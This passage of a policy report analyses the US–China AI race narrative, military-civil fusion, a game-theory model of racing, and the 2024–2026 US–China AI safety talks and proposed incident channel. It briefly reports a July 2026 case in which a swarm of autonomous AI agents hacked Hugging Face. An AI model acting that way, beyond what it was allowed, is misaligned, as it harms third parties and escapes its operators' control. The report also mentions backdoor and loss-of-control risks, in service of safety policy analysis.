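Companies and investors have also cited the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests on powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute (2025)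 describes the same tactic in fights over antitrust, data privacy and public funding for AI.

Companies have cited the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States wins, while Nvidia argues that America "wins" by selling its technology to the world. This disagreement makes it unlikely that talk of a race is a single coordinated campaign. The race seems to be more of a common argument that anyone can use when asking Washington for something.

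The Transformer article's author wrote the research paper behind it with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, so the article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving also funded CSET and RAND, and the author lists both among the organisations that shaped Joe Biden's China policy. The author was therefore at least willing to criticise the funder's other grantees.

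Claims about a Chinese threat can be true even when the people making them stand to profit. A defence contractor would benefit from a real threat as much as from an imaginary one, and some people who promoted the race were also afraid of it. Eric Schmidt of the NSCAI and Wang of Scale AI later warned, in a paper with Dan Hendrycks that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. The lobbying is still a good reason to check what companies say about China. Altman's 2017 claim that China had an AGI Manhattan Project looks weak, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could find no sign of one eight years later.

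### The replies

The critics' evidence is mostly about the intentions of the Chinese government, not of Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, as Transformer acknowledges. The critics themselves describe the American sprint as one between companies, so the lack of a state project in China does not seem to show that Chinese companies are not taking part.

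Those companies are also closer to their American rivals than their budgets suggest. In April 2026 Chan put China's best models "several months or more" behind the American ones. He attributes their closeness to more efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, says China is behind "but not by years".

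People draw opposite conclusions from this closeness. Advocates of racing see a lead of a few months as a reason to hurry. Dan Wang thinks Chinese laboratories would follow soon after an American breakthrough, so the United States could not keep superintelligence to itself, just as it could not with the atomic bomb. Abiri argues similarly, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Both arguments fail if a few months' lead is enough to make the leader unbeatable, which nobody has been able to test.

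Beijing could also change its mind quickly. Trivium notes that AI agents had become popular only a few months before the five-year plan appeared, and the planners still included them. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies, and Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China largely self-sufficient in chips. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was near, they could redirect money and data centres fairly fast, but Trivium says the state can do only so much to speed up chip development.

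Analysts also disagree about how Beijing sees AI. Transformer cites an article by China's economic planning agency that compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and takes this to mean that Chinese officials don't think of it as a decisive weapon. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, replies that Beijing sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology". The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* agrees with Transformer that the five-year plan puts wide adoption first, but reads the plan as a bid for geopolitical leverage as well as growth. That reading supports the claim that the two countries are competing for leadership, which critics of the race narrative mostly accept. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, for example, call some rivalry in AI "inevitable for now".

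Finally, military competition would continue even if everyone gave up on AGI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese academic articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022, many by officers and defence engineers. In nearly all of them, the writers urge China to act, and they write more about catching up with the United States than about overtaking it. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote that a military which falls behind in AI may never catch up, because war may leave it no time to do so. The sample leans towards enthusiasts and ends before ChatGPT had much effect, but it is good evidence that many Chinese strategists believe they are in a military race.

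The study also shows each country reacting to the other. Chinese interest in AI grew sharply after the Pentagon announced a strategy in 2014 to keep its technological edge, and again after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. That year the White House published two reports on AI. Analysts cited in the study say China's national AI plan of July 2017 closely resembled the American one. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from that Chinese plan.

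### When a mistaken belief matters

A game can illustrate how belief in a race might create one. Two countries each choose to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival races with probability *p*, holding back is worth an average of 3(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 3 − 3*p*, and racing is worth an average of 2(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 2 − *p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is below one half.

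Suppose the United States and China each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. American officials at first put the probability that China will race at 0.3. Holding back then has an expected value of 2.1 and racing 1.7, so they hold back. Later they take military-civil fusion as proof that China is sprinting to AGI, and raise the probability to 0.7. Now holding back is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3, so they race. Chinese leaders see this, reason the same way and race too. Both countries get 1 instead of 3, and China's decision to race appears to confirm the American officials' misreading of fusion.

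*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns of this kind of mistake and cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before. It recommends better intelligence, such as using electricity grid data to estimate how much power Chinese data centres consume. In the game, better intelligence would help only if it moved *p* across one-half. An official whose *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after reading about fusion is more worried but still holds back.

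The result changes if racing alone pays 4. Racing is then worth 4 − 3*p*, which is always 1 more than holding back. Both countries therefore race whatever they believe about each other, even though both would prefer mutual restraint, at 3 each, to a mutual race, at 1 each. A second Lowy Institute article describes AGI in roughly these terms, with a first-mover advantage so large that each side would launch an unsafe system to avoid coming second. In that case, a correct reading of military-civil fusion would not change either country's choice, and critics would have to dispute the payoff of 4 instead. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether the first to reach AGI would get a lasting lead, and Rendall and colleagues add that winning is worth little if the winner loses control of the AI.

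The table's value of 1 for a mutual race is also open to dispute. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If she is right, a mutual race is less bad than that value indicates.

For military AI, *p* is already close to 1, because both the PLA and the Pentagon are buying it. Evidence that only a small share of Chinese technology companies do military work is little reason to lower *p*.

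Fusion can also change the payoffs. If the PLA could quickly use whatever China's civilian laboratories built, holding back alone would be more dangerous. If the payoff for holding back alone is −1 instead of 0, and the payoff for racing alone is again 2, holding back is better only when *p* is below one third. An official who overestimates how well fusion works could then choose to race at *p* = 0.4, even though the rival will probably hold back.

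## What military-civil fusion means for US–China talks on AI safety

A government that overestimates its rival's wish to race may race needlessly, and talking to the rival is a fairly easy way to check its intentions. American and Chinese officials have met about AI several times since 2024. By late 2026 the two governments had promised to keep talking and to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though neither had explained how the warnings would work.

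Military-civil fusion complicates US–China talks on AI safety because help that American scientists give to Chinese civilians might reach the PLA. How much this matters depends on the topic.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese presidents first took up AI at a summit in 2023. In May 2024 their governments held a separate dialogue on AI in Geneva and planned further rounds, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Two years later the governments were still discussing whether to create a standing dialogue, so those plans don't seem to have produced one.

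In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The NSCAI had recommended in 2021 that the US seek this commitment. Bucknall and colleagues write that the leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mentions only an agreement to prevent AI control over nuclear decisions. The narrower description is probably safer, because a country could leave the launch decision to a human and still use AI elsewhere in command and control, for example to detect attacks.

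When Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A Fudan University commentary (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework". Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve. In July, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026).

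Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the countries had established an AI dialogue and might hold the next round in about two months. He added that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, but did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

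Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which confirm the dialogue and an agreement to set up the incident channel. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text used "AI" and "in November 2026". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. This seems fair, because the announcements commit the governments to more contact and leave the details for later.

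On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had held technical conversations but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of "major" actions or operations. The narrower wording would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

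The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His statement is compatible with what Bessent described but contains no specific commitment about the PLA. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

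It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should US–China AI talks discuss next?") still had a caption saying the round was set for that month. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a completed round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

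### The incident channel

The proposed channel would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious AI incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each side would warn about incidents involving its own models. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. In a November speech he said the wider dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

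An incident in July 2026 shows why this could be useful. An autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. Washington could have quickly told Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But that would have required OpenAI to notice the problem and tell the government, American officials to judge it serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing to receive the message and believe it.

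The governments have not publicly settled most of these steps. According to EconoTimes, they have not explained in their statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Lim and Kok point out that the plan also gives private companies no role, which is a serious gap because companies run most of the systems that might go wrong. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

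It is also unclear whether the channel would cover military systems. Fusion complicates this because a Chinese company whose model malfunctioned in a PLA drone might know what had gone wrong but be unable to disclose it without revealing military secrets. An American contractor would have much the same problem.

Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not worked reliably. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A new channel would need people who answer it and who, preferably, have practiced using it before a crisis.

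### Would shared safety research help the PLA?

Fusion could obstruct cooperation in at least four ways. Shared research could improve Chinese weapons, civilian negotiators might not speak for the PLA, promises could be hard to verify, and contact with China could be politically damaging at home. On the first, Bucknall and colleagues argue that safety research can strengthen a rival, though they don't discuss military-civil fusion. The other three are inferences from how fusion works and how the two governments have arranged their talks.

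Some safety research can help a rival because it also makes models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make the model safer, but it can also make it better at doing what users, including military users, want.

They assess joint work by four risks. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, improve the rival's AI relative to one's own, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm. They then consider four areas of research:

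| Area | Example | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security, and a partner could hide a backdoor |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government could shape the standards to suit its own interests |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner could misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
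| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests could reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues think verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out sharing those too. Verification mostly confirms an existing claim, so it doesn't have to teach anyone how to build a better model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. But a shared computing cluster can also be used to train a harmful model. Evaluators often need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and those techniques can be useful to anyone. For instance, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks.

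In the strongest American reading of fusion, everything a Chinese civilian partner learns goes to the PLA. Even then, by the same criteria, a shared definition of an AI incident would be harmless. A method for confirming how much compute a data centre had used would give the PLA little, as long as neither side had to reveal how its chips or security systems worked. Joint tests of a model's hacking ability would be much riskier. Fusion therefore rules out some cooperation, but mostly on work that a cautious government would hesitate to share with any rival.

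Some help to a rival's military may even be desirable. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. This lowered the risk of accidental war for both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Washington might similarly want the PLA's AI to malfunction less often. But making an AI targeting system more reliable also makes it a better weapon, a problem that permissive action links didn't raise.

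Official cooperation would also add to a large existing exchange between researchers. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. The PLA can read what they publish whether or not the two governments hold talks.

### Authority, verification and politics

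The US and China hold their AI dialogue as part of trade talks between the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier who oversees economic policy. This arrangement may leave out the PLA, and perhaps the Pentagon too, even though trade negotiators have no authority over how the PLA uses civilian technology.

Xi does have that authority, since he leads the party, the armed forces and the Central Commission. The 2024 nuclear statement and the military agreement that Bessent described each came from a meeting between the two countries' presidents. A lack of military officials would therefore matter less for broad promises than for the detailed work of carrying them out. The separate effort on military crisis communications might fill some of the gap if the people working on it also discuss AI.

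Promises about AI would be hard to verify even without fusion, since counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show what they are used for. If the centre handles both civilian and PLA work, Beijing has a further reason to keep inspectors out. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed hardware checks would not depend on the details of the chips, which might ease this concern, but they think the methods are at an early stage.

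The agreement Bessent described would be even harder to verify. The same targeting software could require an officer's approval for a strike or carry it out alone, depending on a setting that no outsider can see. Chinese inspectors would face the same problem with American weapons. The agreement could still be useful if it changed how each military trained its officers, but neither country should treat it as proof of how the other would behave in a war.

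There is less evidence that fusion makes cooperation politically risky for American officials. An official who supports joint research with China can be accused of helping the PLA, and fusion makes that accusation easy to make and hard to disprove. After Shenzhen, Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead. He may have said this because he expected criticism, or simply because he believes it.

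### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that governments and companies had written mainly for domestic audiences. They graded how far the two sides agreed on each topic. Agreement was strong on the risks from unreliable systems and from systems that give users too little information about how they work. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, bias and poor cybersecurity, and weak on privacy.

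Even when American and Chinese documents name the same danger, they can treat it differently. The American ones focus on how much more AI would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon than information on the internet would. A Chinese state-linked think tank that tests models for hazardous chemicals puts them in the same broad category of illegal content as gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft.

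Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for, and how to stop criminals or terrorists from obtaining powerful models. This need not conflict with Bucknall and colleagues' caution about evaluations, because the governments could agree that developers should test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, and what result would be unacceptable, without showing each other the tests. Abiri similarly suggests in Caixin that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

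Siddiqui and colleagues suggest talks on technical standards for reliability and robustness, limited to commercial products. Fusion makes that limit harder to maintain, because the PLA, whose writers already worry about flawed AI, could also use methods that make a commercial drone more dependable. The topics on which the two countries agree most are therefore not necessarily the safest ones to work on together.

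The study uses documents collected in April 2024, and much of its American evidence comes from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. It sorts the documents by issuer, with categories for companies, party, state and legislature but none for the armed forces, so its results are better evidence about civilian regulators and companies than about the PLA or the Pentagon.

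### The case for and against talking

Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks an incident channel is easily achievable but doubts it will reduce competition much. He says companies will still look for an advantage and the security concerns will remain. His doubts are a good reason not to expect talks to end a race, but they are a weaker objection to the channel, which could prevent a misunderstanding even if both countries kept competing as hard as before.

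Analysts disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". Sun in effect argues that an incident channel requires only that both countries recognise shared vulnerabilities. Sun's view is more persuasive for warnings about accidents, because each side wants to avoid being blamed for an attack it did not order. Chen's view fits disputes such as the one over distillation.

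Washington can also learn from talks how Chinese officials see AI. Rubio said of the technical discussions that "we've heard their perspective, they've heard ours". That is a modest benefit, but a useful one when so much American policy depends on guesses about Chinese intentions. Officials can mislead each other, so their statements are most helpful when American analysts can compare them with other evidence, such as what the PLA buys and where China builds data centres.

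Chen says Beijing sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main problem, because Washington wants to widen its lead. Lim and Kok add that Beijing objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up. American advocates of caution can add to Beijing's suspicion. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that called for a safety slowdown and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the proposed slowdown was meant to keep China behind.

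Such language might also weaken people in China who argue for caution, since their opponents could accuse them of helping the United States. This inference is plausible, but Chen's account of how Beijing sees American motives does not show that Chinese safety advocates have lost influence.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rule tested how far the two governments could separate safety talks from competition. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting went ahead and was friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety.

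The rule evidently did not stop the leaders from talking, but it could still affect the more detailed work. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new chip curbs among the threats to a fragile détente. The AI dialogue began within the trade talks rather than in a separate forum like the one the NSCAI had wanted for crisis talks, so a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt it.
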